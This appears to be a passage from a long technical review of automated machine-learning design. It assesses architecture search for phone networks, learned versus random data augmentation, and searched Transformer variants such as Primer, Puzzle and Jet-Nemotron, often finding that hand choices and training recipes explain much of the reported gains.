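On an ordinary processor (CPU), arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, so operation counts predict latency well. An AI accelerator can do far more arithmetic for every byte it loads, so loading data is often the bottleneck. The rank correlation between operation count and measured latency was 0.96 on the Pixel 6's CPU, 0.86 on the Edge TPU (Google's AI accelerator) in the Pixel 8, and 0.76 on the Pixel 4's signal processor. The roofline formula, with its hardware constants fitted to measurements, reached at least 0.96 on all three.

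In *Once-for-All*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019) time each possible layer once on each device and store the results in a lookup table. The search program then adds up the entries for a candidate's layers instead of timing the whole network. A search for phones can therefore measure or predict speed almost perfectly, but it still estimates accuracy from short training runs or shared weights, which introduce errors.

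### Search followed by human edits

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes how a team at Google combined search with manual work to design two networks. For the larger one, the team reused MnasNet-A1, because searching the same space again gave similar results. The NetAdapt algorithm then narrowed individual layers. At each step, it generated several smaller versions, each of which cut latency by at least 1% of the starting network's latency, and trained each one briefly. It kept the version with the best ratio of accuracy change to latency change. For the smaller network, the team ran a new search with $w = -0.15$, because accuracy varies more with latency in small networks.

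The team then changed parts of the network that were outside the search space. They moved a compute-heavy layer near the end of the network to after the final pooling step, so that it runs once per image instead of at 49 positions, and removed the layers this made unnecessary. This saved 7 ms with almost no loss of accuracy. Cutting the first layer from 32 filters to 16 saved another 2 ms. In the second half of the network, they replaced ReLU with h-swish, a version of the smoother swish function that is faster to compute. This change raised accuracy by 0.7 points and added about 1 ms.

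On a Pixel 1, MobileNetV3-Large matched MnasNet-A1's 75.2% accuracy and ran in 51 ms, compared with 71 ms for MnasNet-A1. The two manual layer changes account for 9 ms of the 20 ms difference. The MnasNet paper reported 78 ms for A1, so latencies from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Part of newer networks' lead over older ones came from better training. When Qin and colleagues retrained the earlier MobileNets with modern recipes, MobileNetV2's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.4% and MobileNetV3's only from 75.2% to 75.5%, which narrowed the gap between them from 3.2 percentage points to 2.1.

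### Enlarging a searched network

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) used MnasNet's search space and reward to find a network to enlarge. The search targeted no particular device, so the reward used the number of operations instead of latency, with a target of 400 million. The resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, resembles MnasNet and reaches 77.1% accuracy. ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network, reaches 76.0% with about ten times as many operations.

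Searching at larger sizes would have cost too much, so Tan and Le wrote a scaling rule. For a chosen size $\varphi$, it multiplies the dimensions of B0 by

$$\text{depth: } 1.2^{\varphi} \qquad \text{width: } 1.1^{\varphi} \qquad \text{image resolution: } 1.15^{\varphi}$$

The number of operations is proportional to depth and to the squares of width and resolution, so raising $\varphi$ by one roughly doubles the count ($1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.92$). The three constants came from a small grid search on B0. The largest network, B7, matched the best ImageNet accuracy of the time, 84.3%, and had 66 million weights where the previous best network had 557 million.

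Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, took a more manual approach. They began with about $10^{18}$ possible networks, trained 500 of them at random for ten epochs each, and looked for what the good ones had in common. They turned each pattern into a rule, such as making later stages wider, and sampled again from the smaller space. The final space, RegNet, has six parameters and about 300 million designs. To build a network of a given size, they tried 25 random settings and kept the best.

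Radosavovic and colleagues then trained RegNets and EfficientNets with the same basic 100-epoch recipe. At about 0.4 billion operations, the model size used in the original search, EfficientNet-B0 had an error of 24.9% and the RegNet 25.9%. At about 4 billion, the RegNet had the lower error, 20.6% against 21.2%. EfficientNet-B5, at 9.9 billion, had an error of 21.5%, while a RegNet with 8 billion had 20.1%. The RegNet was also more than four times as fast on a server GPU, because larger EfficientNets take larger images and so have to store and move much more data.

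The plain training recipe probably suited the large EfficientNets badly. B5 did worse than the smaller B4, and B5's published error, with a longer and more elaborate recipe, is 16.7%. Still, the searched network was ahead at the size used in the search and lost its lead when enlarged.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) designed the network in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* entirely by hand. They started from ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time, mostly copying choices from Transformers for images. A modern training recipe alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Changes such as larger filters, fewer activation functions and separate layers for shrinking the image raised it to 82.0%. ConvNeXt-L, the largest version they trained at standard resolution on ImageNet alone, matched EfficientNet-B7's 84.3% with slightly fewer operations. It processed 147 images per second on a server GPU, against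 B7's 55, but has three times as many weights.

Trained only on ImageNet, EfficientNetV2-L, a later network found by search, reached 85.7% accuracy at 84 images per second, while the hand-designed ConvNeXt-L at its larger image size reached 85.5% at 50. When both families were pretrained on a larger dataset, ConvNeXt-B matched EfficientNetV2-L's 86.8% and was slightly faster. So hand design and search were about equal on servers.

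### One trained network for many devices

MnasNet's search produced networks for one phone. Cai and colleagues wanted to serve many devices without repeating the search and training for each one, so they trained a single network, Once-for-All, that contains more than $10^{19}$ smaller ones. People chose the layer type and the overall structure, which came from MobileNetV3, and the search chooses the depth of each block, the width and filter size of each layer, and the image size.

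The smaller networks share weights, which normally makes them interfere with one another. Cai and colleagues reduced this by training the largest network first and then gradually adding networks with smaller filters, fewer layers and narrower layers. The network they picked for the Pixel 1 without this ordering had an accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 76.0% for a similar network trained with it. They then measured the accuracy of 16,000 of the smaller networks and trained a predictor on the results. For a new device, an evolutionary search needs only this predictor and the device's latency table.

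Without further training, the searched network reached 76.0% accuracy and ran in 58 ms, the same time as MobileNetV3-Large, which reached 75.2%. Another 75 epochs of training raised the searched network's accuracy to 76.9%. The chosen architectures were less accurate when Cai and colleagues trained them from scratch, so some of the gain comes from the inherited weights. The search also adapted the designs to the chip. On one programmable chip built for 3-by-3 filters, it used only that size, while on an Intel processor more than half the operations used larger filters.

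Once-for-All's shared network took 1,200 GPU-hours to train, and collecting data for its predictor took another 40, regardless of the number of devices. Cai and colleagues put MnasNet's search at 40,000 GPU-hours per device. MobileNetV2 needs no search but takes 150 GPU-hours to train. If every device gets its own network, Once-for-All uses fewer GPU-hours in total than MobileNetV2 from the ninth device onward. Its networks are also more accurate. A developer who installs the same MobileNetV2 on every phone trains it only once, so the saving depends on needing a separate network for each device.

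### One design for every chip

Maintaining many networks is also a burden, and *Discovering Multi-Hardware Mobile Models via Architecture Search* (2021) proposed searching for a single architecture that runs well on several chips. Qin and colleagues designed MobileNetV4 with the same aim. They allowed only operations that most phone chips run efficiently, which ruled out squeeze-and-excitation. They designed a block with two optional depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of the image data separately. The search chose which of these convolutions each block used, their filter sizes, the layer widths and the number of blocks. The researchers themselves fixed the first layer, copied the last layers from MobileNetV3, and added attention layers to some versions.

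The search timed candidates only on Edge TPUs, but the networks it found were also fast on other chips. The medium network has an accuracy of 79.9% and takes 11.4 ms on a Pixel 6 CPU and 1.1 ms on a Pixel 8 Edge TPU. MobileOne-S4, a hand-designed network, has an accuracy of 79.4% and takes 26.7 ms and 1.7 ms on the same two chips.

ConvNeXt, which did well on servers, is slow on phones. ConvNeXt-S reaches 83.1% ImageNet accuracy and takes 315 ms on the Pixel 6 CPU, while the large MobileNetV4 reaches 82.9% and takes 60 ms. But a hand-designed network can be faster on the chip it was made for. FastViT-SA24, tuned for Apple's AI accelerator, reaches 82.6% and takes 2.4 ms on an iPhone 13, compared with 3.0 ms for the large MobileNetV4, but FastViT-SA24 takes 172 ms on the Pixel 6 CPU.

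Other results suggest that the search contributed only part of the improvement. When Qin and colleagues limited the search to a single block type modelled on ConvNeXt, accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 83.2%, at the same latency. Training also differed between networks. The small MobileNetV4 trained for 9,600 epochs and reached 73.8%, slightly below the 74.0% of the retrained first MobileNet, a hand-designed network from 2017. The small MobileNetV4 is much faster on the Pixel 6 CPU, at 2.4 ms against 6.1 ms, but only slightly faster on the Edge TPU, at 0.7 ms against 0.8 ms.

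The table lists one network from each project. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Network | What the search chose | What people set | ImageNet accuracy | Latency | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet-A1 | Layer type, width and number in each block | Outline from MobileNetV2 | 75.2% | 78 ms (Pixel 1) | 288 TPU-days |
| MobileNetV3-Large | MnasNet-A1 as a start, then narrower layers | First and last layers, h-swish | 75.2% | 51 ms (Pixel 1) | – |
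| EfficientNet-B0 | Same choices as MnasNet | Rule for enlarging it to B1–B7 | 77.1% | – | – |
| Once-for-All | Depth, width, filter size, image size | Layer type and outline from MobileNetV3 | 76.0% | 58 ms (Pixel 1) | 1,240 GPU-hours, including training |
| MobileNetV4, medium | Optional convolutions, widths, number of blocks | Block design, first and last layers | 79.9% | 11.4 ms (Pixel 6 CPU) | – |

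### What phones run in 2025 and 2026

Google has repeatedly used architecture search to design networks for new phone chips. Howard and Gupta (2019), in *Introducing the Next Generation of On-Device Vision Models*, presented MobileNetV3 and a version for the Edge TPU, whose design Google also used in the Pixel 4's AI chip. Gupta and White (2021), in *Improved On-Device ML on Pixel 6, with Neural Architecture Search*, described architecture search for the Pixel 6's new chip. MobileNetV4's large network became part of MLPerf Mobile, an industry speed test for phones.

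By 2025 attention had moved to language models that run on the phone and also accept images and sound. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* presents one such model, which processes images with a network called MobileNet-V5. According to the model-hosting company Hugging Face, this network has 300 million weights and handles 60 frames per second on a Pixel. The news site The Decoder describes it as a larger network that builds on MobileNet-V4. In *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) wrote that the same architecture would also advance Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model.

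A descendant of a searched network was therefore still in use in 2025, but it is unclear whether Google ran a new search to design it. MobileNet-V5 has about eight times as many weights as the largest MobileNetV4, and people may have enlarged the older design by hand, as Tan and Le did with EfficientNet. Phone chips also keep changing. The Pixel 11's AI processor has 50% more computing power than its predecessor, according to Android Authority's *The Tensor G6's new TPU is secretly the best Pixel 11 upgrade* (2026). Developers can run a new search for each chip, but a faster chip also lets them run a larger network without searching for a more efficient design.

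## AutoAugment and the simpler methods that replaced it

Google researchers, including Zoph and Le, also tried to automate data augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Their method, AutoAugment, searched for the best alterations and improved accuracy on all the main image benchmarks of 2018. Three years later, a method that picks alterations at random, with no tuning, did as well or better. Most recipes for training image classifiers now use random methods like this.

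### How AutoAugment chose a policy

Augmentation works because many changes to an image leave its label correct. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight rotation, so training on rotated copies makes a network less sensitive to small rotations. The changes that preserve the label depend on the data, so mirroring works for photographs of animals but not for handwritten digits. Until 2018, people chose which changes to use, and their choices for ImageNet had changed little since 2012.

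*AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a controller like the one in NASNet to choose image augmentations. The controller outputs a policy made of five sub-policies, each with two operations in a fixed order. Each operation has a probability and a strength. For every image in a batch, the training program picks one sub-policy at random and applies it. One sub-policy for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, shears the image with probability 0.9 at strength 7 out of 10, then inverts its colours with probability 0.8. Under this sub-policy, an image gets both changes 72% of the time, only the shear 18%, only the inversion 8%, and neither 2%.

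The search space had 16 operations. Fourteen came from a standard Python image library, and the other two were cutout and a method that blends pairs of images. A policy has ten operations, each with one of 10 strengths and one of 11 probabilities, so there are $(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10}$, or about $2.9 \times 10^{32}$, possible policies.

The controller sampled about 15,000 policies for each dataset. AutoAugment scored each policy by training a small network with it on a subset of the data, either 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images or 6,000 ImageNet images from 120 of the 1,000 classes. It then combined the five best policies into one with 25 sub-policies and trained full-size networks with it. The search took about 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

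On CIFAR-10, the policy lowered the error of Wide-ResNet-28-10, a hand-designed network, from 3.1% with cutout to 2.6%, and that of the best network from 2.3% to 1.5%. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6% and a large AmoebaNet's from 83.1% to 83.5%. The ImageNet policy also helped on five other datasets without a new search. On one of them, a dataset of car models, it cut the error from 6.4% to 5.2%.

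The ResNet-50 result probably overstates the gain. The 76.3% baseline came from an earlier paper, while the AutoAugment team trained their network for 270 epochs. In *TrivialAugment*, Müller and Hutter (2021) trained a ResNet-50 for 270 epochs with ordinary augmentation and reached 77.2%. By that comparison, the policy accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.3 points.

### RandAugment and the trouble with small proxies

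Much the same team questioned the proxy task itself in *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019). They trained Wide-ResNets of seven widths on CIFAR-10, applying one random operation to each image and varying a single strength, shared by all operations, from 0 to 30. The best strength rose steadily with network width. When they kept the network fixed and trained it on eight subsets of the data, the best strength also rose with the number of images.

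Small datasets gained more accuracy from augmentation than large ones, but they needed a milder form of it. The need for milder augmentation was unexpected because people usually think of augmentation as a remedy for too little data. The team guessed that heavy distortion drowns out the signal when there are few training images.

AutoAugment searched with a small network and a small dataset. Both choices favour weak alterations, so the resulting policy is probably too mild for a large network trained on the full dataset. The 2018 results show that the policy still helps there, but it isn't the best one.

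RandAugment therefore drops the separate search. It chooses among 14 operations with equal probability and has two settings: $N$, the number of operations applied to each image, and $M$, the strength they all share. A developer tries a few values of each on the real task. Sharing one strength sacrifices little accuracy. When Cubuk and colleagues tuned the strength of rotation separately and kept the rest fixed, accuracy improved by less than 0.2 points.

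On ImageNet, the best $M$ was 9 for ResNet-50 and 17 for the larger EfficientNet-B5. RandAugment matched AutoAugment's 77.6% on ResNet-50 and beat it on the bigger networks, with 83.9% against 83.3% on EfficientNet-B5 and 85.0% against 84.4% on B7. One would expect this pattern if the proxy had made AutoAugment's policy too mild. The EfficientNet comparison is somewhat loose, though, because the AutoAugment figures came from Tan and Le's earlier paper, not a rerun.

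### TrivialAugment

TrivialAugment, Müller and Hutter's method, has no settings to tune. For each image, it randomly picks one operation and a strength from 0 to 30, then applies the operation at that strength. To compare it with the earlier methods, Müller and Hutter reran them in their own code with the same network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, and the same training recipe. They used the published policies and settings instead of repeating the searches.

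The table gives test accuracies from these runs. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The SVHN column is for its core set of 73,000 images. Fast AutoAugment searches for AutoAugment-style policies with less compute. Search compute is in multiples of one ordinary training run.

| Method | Search cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 0 | 97.03% | 82.22% | 97.12% |
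| AutoAugment | 40–800 | 97.31% | 82.91% | 97.99% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 1 | 97.43% | 83.27% | – |
| RandAugment | 4–80 | 97.12% | 83.10% | 98.06% |
| TrivialAugment, RandAugment's operations | 0 | 97.46% | 83.54% | 98.05% |
| TrivialAugment, wider range of strengths | 0 | 97.46% | 84.33% | 98.11% |

The RandAugment row may slightly understate the method's accuracy. Müller and Hutter could not reproduce its published scores, which are about 0.2 points higher on each dataset. By the published figures, RandAugment beats TrivialAugment on SVHN, with 98.3%, but remains behind on the other two datasets. They also tuned RandAugment on a smaller network by trying all 90 combinations of $N$ and $M$. It reached 96.42% on CIFAR-10, while TrivialAugment reached 96.62% with a single training run.

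Random strengths work well even though the best strength depends on the size of the network, partly because a random draw gives every network a mixture of mild and severe changes. On CIFAR-100, having this mixture mattered more than having many intermediate values. TrivialAugment reached 82.98% accuracy when every operation ran at full strength, 83.46% when it chose between the lowest and highest strengths, and 83.54% with the whole range.

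### What the list of operations contributed

The cleanest test of the search is to give both methods the same operations. Using AutoAugment's list, TrivialAugment reached 97.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.31% for the searched policy. The results were 83.34% and 82.91% on CIFAR-100, and 98.04% and 97.99% on SVHN. Drawing uniformly at random from the list therefore produced the whole improvement over ordinary augmentation, and the searched probabilities, strengths and pairings had no detectable benefit in these experiments.

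An experiment in the AutoAugment paper seems to contradict this and suggests that the search had found something valuable. When Cubuk and colleagues randomized the probabilities and strengths in their CIFAR-10 policy, the average error rose from 2.6% to 3.0%. When they randomized the operations as well, it rose to 3.1%, no better than cutout alone.

The two results are probably compatible. Each random policy in the 2018 experiment was drawn once and kept for the whole training run, so the network was trained on the same limited set of combinations throughout. TrivialAugment draws again for every image and eventually covers every operation at every strength. The searched policy beat a typical fixed random one, but drawing again for each image gives more variety than either.

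The search found real differences between datasets. It often chose colour inversion for SVHN, where a digit stays the same digit in any colour, and almost never for CIFAR-10. When Müller and Hutter later removed inversion from TrivialAugment's list, accuracy fell by 0.07 points on SVHN and rose by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the search's choices, but differences that small could easily be noise.

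Changing the list itself had larger effects. In the RandAugment experiments, adding rotation to a random subset of operations raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while adding posterization, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by 0.3. Adding blurring, smoothing and flips to AutoAugment's list lowered TrivialAugment's accuracy on SVHN by 0.4 points. Widening the strength ranges, for instance by allowing rotations of up to 135 degrees instead of 30, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.8 points, which is more than the gap between AutoAugment and TrivialAugment on the same operations.

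People chose both the list of operations and the ranges, which left the search strategy little to contribute, as with random search over cells. The list may need more care in less familiar domains. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) found that TrivialAugment beat no augmentation on most tasks when it used all 14 candidate operations, and on every task when it used the best selection of operations for that task.

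### Cheaper searches and cases where learning wins

AutoAugment was only a first attempt at learning augmentation policies, and Fast AutoAugment later largely solved the problem of its long search. Fast AutoAugment trains networks on unaltered images, then looks for alterations under which those networks still classify held-out images correctly. No network needs retraining during the search, which makes it much faster. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) puts the search time at a thousandth of AutoAugment's. In Müller and Hutter's runs, Fast AutoAugment was slightly more accurate than AutoAugment and slightly less accurate than TrivialAugment.

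Other methods learn the augmentation policy during training. Population Based Augmentation (2019) learns a schedule, so the alterations can change from one epoch to the next. Adversarial AutoAugment rewards policies that currently give the network the highest training loss, and trains on eight differently altered copies of each batch. It had some of the best published results, but when Müller and Hutter also trained with TrivialAugment on eight copies of each batch, the two methods were within 0.12 points of each other in all four comparisons.

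Learned policies do perform better in a few cases. On a CIFAR-10 training set cut to 4,000 images, AutoAugment reached 87.7% accuracy with Wide-ResNet-28-10, and RandAugment reached 86.8%. The lead is real, but AutoAugment had searched for its policy on a proxy dataset of the same size. Cubuk and colleagues then let RandAugment learn a probability for each operation by gradient descent, which raised its accuracy to 87.4%. On the full dataset, the same change added only 0.1 points. It also requires applying every operation to every image, which they thought would take too much computation for large images.

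In object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them, AutoAugment scored 40.4 to RandAugment's 40.1 with one network, and 42.1 to 41.9 with a larger one. AutoAugment's search took about 15,000 GPU-hours, while RandAugment tried six settings. AutoAugment also had special operations for the boxes around objects, so its list of operations may explain its lead here too. TrivialAugment does not work well for detection without tuning.

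More recent work has moved away from searching over fixed policies. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (Xiao, Yu and Yu, 2025) adjusts the augmentation to each image using a hand-written complexity score, and reports 78.31% accuracy on ImageNet without any search. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) uses a language model to design new transformations, on the grounds that all the earlier methods searched within a fixed set.

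### What current recipes use

RandAugment is the most common default for training image classifiers with labels. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) lists eight training recipes for models in timm, a popular library of image networks, and seven use RandAugment. It is also the default for classification in the YOLO software, according to Ultralytics' *Configuration* page. For object detection, the software uses hand-set colour changes, shifts and flips, and mosaics of four images.

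The main alternative is TrivialAugment. The developers of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, chose it for their standard training recipe after AutoAugment and RandAugment failed to beat it, according to *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021). It added 0.3 points to ResNet-50's accuracy, out of a total improvement of 4.7. Longer training added 1.8, though the developers note that it helps partly because of strong augmentation.

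Many developers skip even RandAugment's small search. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a strength of 9 for networks of several sizes, and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) uses the same value as part of what it calls the standard protocol. Nine was the best strength for ResNet-50 in 2019, but the experiment that motivated RandAugment implies that larger networks need a higher one. These recipes use RandAugment without the tuning that was meant to be its advantage.

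Some teams have gone back to choosing operations by hand. Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022), in *DeiT III*, suspected that RandAugment, which its designers had developed on convolutional networks, suited vision Transformers poorly. They replaced it with a random choice among greyscale, blurring and solarization (inverting the brighter pixels), and got better results.

Large datasets reduce the need for any of these methods. DINOv2, an image model from Meta that learns without labels, normally uses a hand-picked set of crops, colour changes and blurs. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab et al., 2024) trained it on a larger version of ImageNet with only cropping and masking, and a simple classifier on its features still reached 84.0% on the standard ImageNet test. The full set of augmentations did slightly better, but the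 gap was much smaller than in earlier studies on the smaller ImageNet, where removing a single augmentation lowered accuracy by ten or more points.

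## Searching for better Transformers

Language models, unlike neural networks built for phones, are too large for anyone to train and compare thousands of full-size candidates. Between 2019 and 2021, a group at Google therefore evolved small Transformers and enlarged the winners. One change they found, an activation function called squared ReLU, is in some current models. Since 2024, several companies have instead searched for the best arrangement of existing layer types, often starting from an already trained language model. These searches have made models much faster to run, but people still have to invent new layers.

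### Evolving the Transformer

David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le published the Evolved Transformer in 2019. To find it, they extended NASNet's search space until it could represent a Transformer and filled the first population with copies of the original one. Mutations then changed the operations and connections. They saved computation by continuing to train a candidate only if its early results were good enough.

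*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched at a lower level. Its candidates are short programs in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that define one block of a language model. Each instruction applies a basic function, such as addition, a logarithm or a matrix multiplication, and has fields for its inputs, a constant and an output size. Attention is a subprogram built from these functions, and the evolutionary search can alter it like any other subprogram.

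Most programs in a space this open are useless. Seventy-eight percent of random programs as long as the Transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. For this reason, So and colleagues again started from copies of the Transformer.

So and colleagues judged each candidate by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after a fixed amount of computation. Under a fixed budget, a change that doubles the time per training step is still worthwhile if it cuts the number of steps to a third. The target budget was 24 hours on a TPU chip, but they used seven hours as a proxy and dropped the worse half of the candidates at each intermediate check, which reduced the average to 1.1 hours per candidate. The search covered about 25,000 candidates and took roughly 27,500 TPU-hours, and they retrained the best 100 to pick a winner.

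### What Primer changed

Two changes account for most of Primer's advantage. One is in the feed-forward layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. The original Transformer uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer squares the result:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\; W_1 x)^2$$

Squared ReLU is closely related to gated layers that people had already designed. One of these, ReGLU, computes $Ux \odot \max(0, Vx)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $U = V$, this equals $\max(0, Ux)^2$, so squared ReLU works like a gated layer with one fewer matrix.

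The other change is in attention. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares each query with the keys of earlier tokens, and adds up the values of those that match. Primer first mixes each of the three with its two predecessors. For one channel of the query at position $t$,

$$\tilde q_t = a_0 q_t + a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2}$$

where training sets the three numbers $a$ separately for each channel. This is a depthwise convolution of width three. With it, a query or key describes a short run of tokens instead of a single one.

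Most of the other changes helped little outside the search task. Making the feed-forward layer 12 times as wide as its input greatly improved models with 35 million weights, the size used in the search, but helped larger ones less. A set of scaling factors after the attention step lowered perplexity but worked only for texts of one fixed length. Sharing weights between queries and keys generally made results worse, and multiplying some values by −1.12 made no difference. To find the two changes worth recommending, So and colleagues had to test them one by one in two codebases.

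### How much Primer saved

Primer's compute savings depend heavily on the baseline. At 537 million weights, Primer reached the final perplexity of T5, an earlier Google language model, with 4.2 times less compute. But So and colleagues also trained a T5 with two human-designed improvements, SwiGLU and RMSNorm. The original T5 needed 15,700 TPU-hours to reach that perplexity, the improved T5 needed 4,600, and Primer needed 3,800. Changes that people had already made were therefore enough for most of the saving. The improved T5 reached a lower perplexity after 16,500 TPU-hours, which Primer matched in 8,300. Such ratios grow when the baseline trains for longer than it should, as So and colleagues acknowledge.

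In the largest test, with 1.9 billion weights, Primer matched a Transformer with an older activation function, GELU, using a third of the compute. Of 27 language tasks, it did better on five, worse on one and equally well on the rest. The baseline run took about 71,800 TPU-hours, so Primer would have saved about 48,000, on newer and faster chips than those used in the search. By that comparison, a single large run would have saved at least as much compute as the whole search used. The compute needed for the search therefore does not explain why few developers adopted Primer.

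### Retesting published changes

A more likely explanation is that most changes to the Transformer, whether people or programs find them, stop helping in someone else's setup. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, trained 51 variants in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights and differed from the original Transformer in only two small ways. All but a few variants had about as many weights or operations as the baseline, and nearly all used the same training settings. The researchers measured pretraining loss, then tested the models on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation.

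Most variants did not meaningfully improve on the baseline. Those that did were mainly small changes, such as gated activations and RMSNorm, or designs that added weights or ran more slowly. Several other successful variants came from the codebase used for the tests. SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without reducing speed.

The Evolved Transformer was one of the disappointments. Its loss was 1.863, and it trained 12% more slowly than the baseline despite needing fewer operations. It scored higher than the baseline on language understanding (73.7 against 71.7) and almost the same on translation, but much lower on summarization (10.8 against 17.8).

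Fixed settings may have put some variants at a disadvantage. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one hand-designed variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and neither matched the baseline. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 other changes, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. After correction for the number of comparisons, only two changes were significantly better than the baseline, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

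Squared ReLU did slightly better than SwiGLU in this test, raising average accuracy on 12 tasks from 48.3% to 48.8% in the smaller model and from 49.9% to 50.8% in the larger one. Each figure for squared ReLU comes from a single run, and the smaller model's gain was not significant after the correction. Squared ReLU is still a reasonable choice because it is simpler than SwiGLU and did at least as well.

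Some developers use squared ReLU, including Nvidia in the feed-forward layers of its Nemotron-H models, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). But Zhao and colleagues describe SwiGLU as part of the standard design of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. That design also lacks Primer's convolutions. Similar convolutions are common in linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention that needs less computation, though it is unclear whether they came from Primer. The Evolved Transformer's layout did not become standard.

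### Puzzle: replacing parts of a trained model

A search that starts from a trained model avoids most of the computation needed to train candidates. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia applied this idea to Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wanted a version that runs faster on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and loses as little quality as possible.

Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has six options: the original, three versions that store fewer keys and values, a single matrix multiplication, and nothing. The feed-forward part has nine, including six narrower versions. This gives 54 combinations per layer and $54^{80}$, or about $10^{138}$, possible 80-layer models.

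Puzzle first trains each replacement to imitate the part it would replace, given the same input. The attention and feed-forward options train separately, so a layer needs at most 15 small training jobs instead of 54, and about a billion tokens of text are enough. The program then measures every option's speed and memory use on the target chip. To estimate the damage, it puts one replacement at a time into the original model and measures how far the predictions shift. If $s_{ij}$ is the damage from option $j$ in layer $i$ and $t_{ij}$ is its running time, the search solves

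$$\min_x \sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le T, \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the model uses option $j$ in layer $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the time limit. Similar constraints cover memory and throughput. A standard solver finds a good answer within seconds, because no candidate has to run as a whole model.

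Adding up the damage from separate replacements ignores the slightly wrong inputs that each replaced layer passes to the next. The last step repairs some of the resulting damage by training the assembled model to match the original's outputs. Bercovich and colleagues used 45 billion tokens for this training, while Meta had trained the original on 15 trillion.

The result, Nemotron-51B, has 2.17 times the original's throughput and keeps 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 78.4% before the final training and 80.2% after, compared with 81.7% for the original. Nvidia also released a 49-billion-weight model made the same way.

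### Jet-Nemotron: where to keep full attention

Ordinary attention caches a key and a value for every earlier token, so the cache grows with the text and slows generation. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary, which makes it faster but worse at retrieving details. Hybrid models use mostly linear attention and a few full-attention layers. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) used search to decide which layers should get which kind of attention.

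Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jet-Nemotron*, did this with a trained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They froze its feed-forward weights and worked in four steps:

1. They added a linear-attention path beside every attention layer, trained random combinations of paths to imitate the original model, and searched for the best positions for full attention. The final 2-billion-weight model keeps it in only two layers, chosen for retrieval, plus two layers whose attention covers a limited window, chosen for MMLU.
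2. They compared existing types of linear attention in those positions and picked one called Gated DeltaNet.
3. They designed a new version by hand, JetBlock, whose convolution filters change with the input.
4. They ran a small grid search over the number and size of the attention heads, with the size of the cache held fixed.

The grid search over head sizes improved accuracy more than the new layer, JetBlock, did. JetBlock raised MMLU accuracy from 55.6% to 56.3% and a maths average from 32.3% to 32.8%. Resizing the heads then raised them to 58.1% and 34.9%. Gu and colleagues also found that the learned positions for full attention clearly beat evenly spaced ones on MMLU.

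With texts of 64,000 tokens, the finished model generates 2,885 tokens per second on an H100, while Qwen3-1.7B generates 61. Gu and colleagues emphasize this 47-fold speed-up, but the speed-up over Qwen2.5-1.5B, the older model they started from, is 12-fold. At 256,000 tokens, the speed-up over Qwen3 rises to 53.6-fold. The new model was no less accurate on MMLU, where it scored 60.8%, compared with 60.3% for Qwen3 and 59.5% for Qwen2.5.

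Gu and colleagues caution that these designs may not be the best ones for training from scratch. In a trained model, layers already do different jobs, so it matters which ones keep full attention, whereas a model trained from scratch can adapt to its layout. Nvidia's own Nemotron-H family, released the same year in sizes up to 56 billion weights, spaces its attention layers evenly, as *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes. They make up about 8% of all layers.

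### LFM2: testing on the target device

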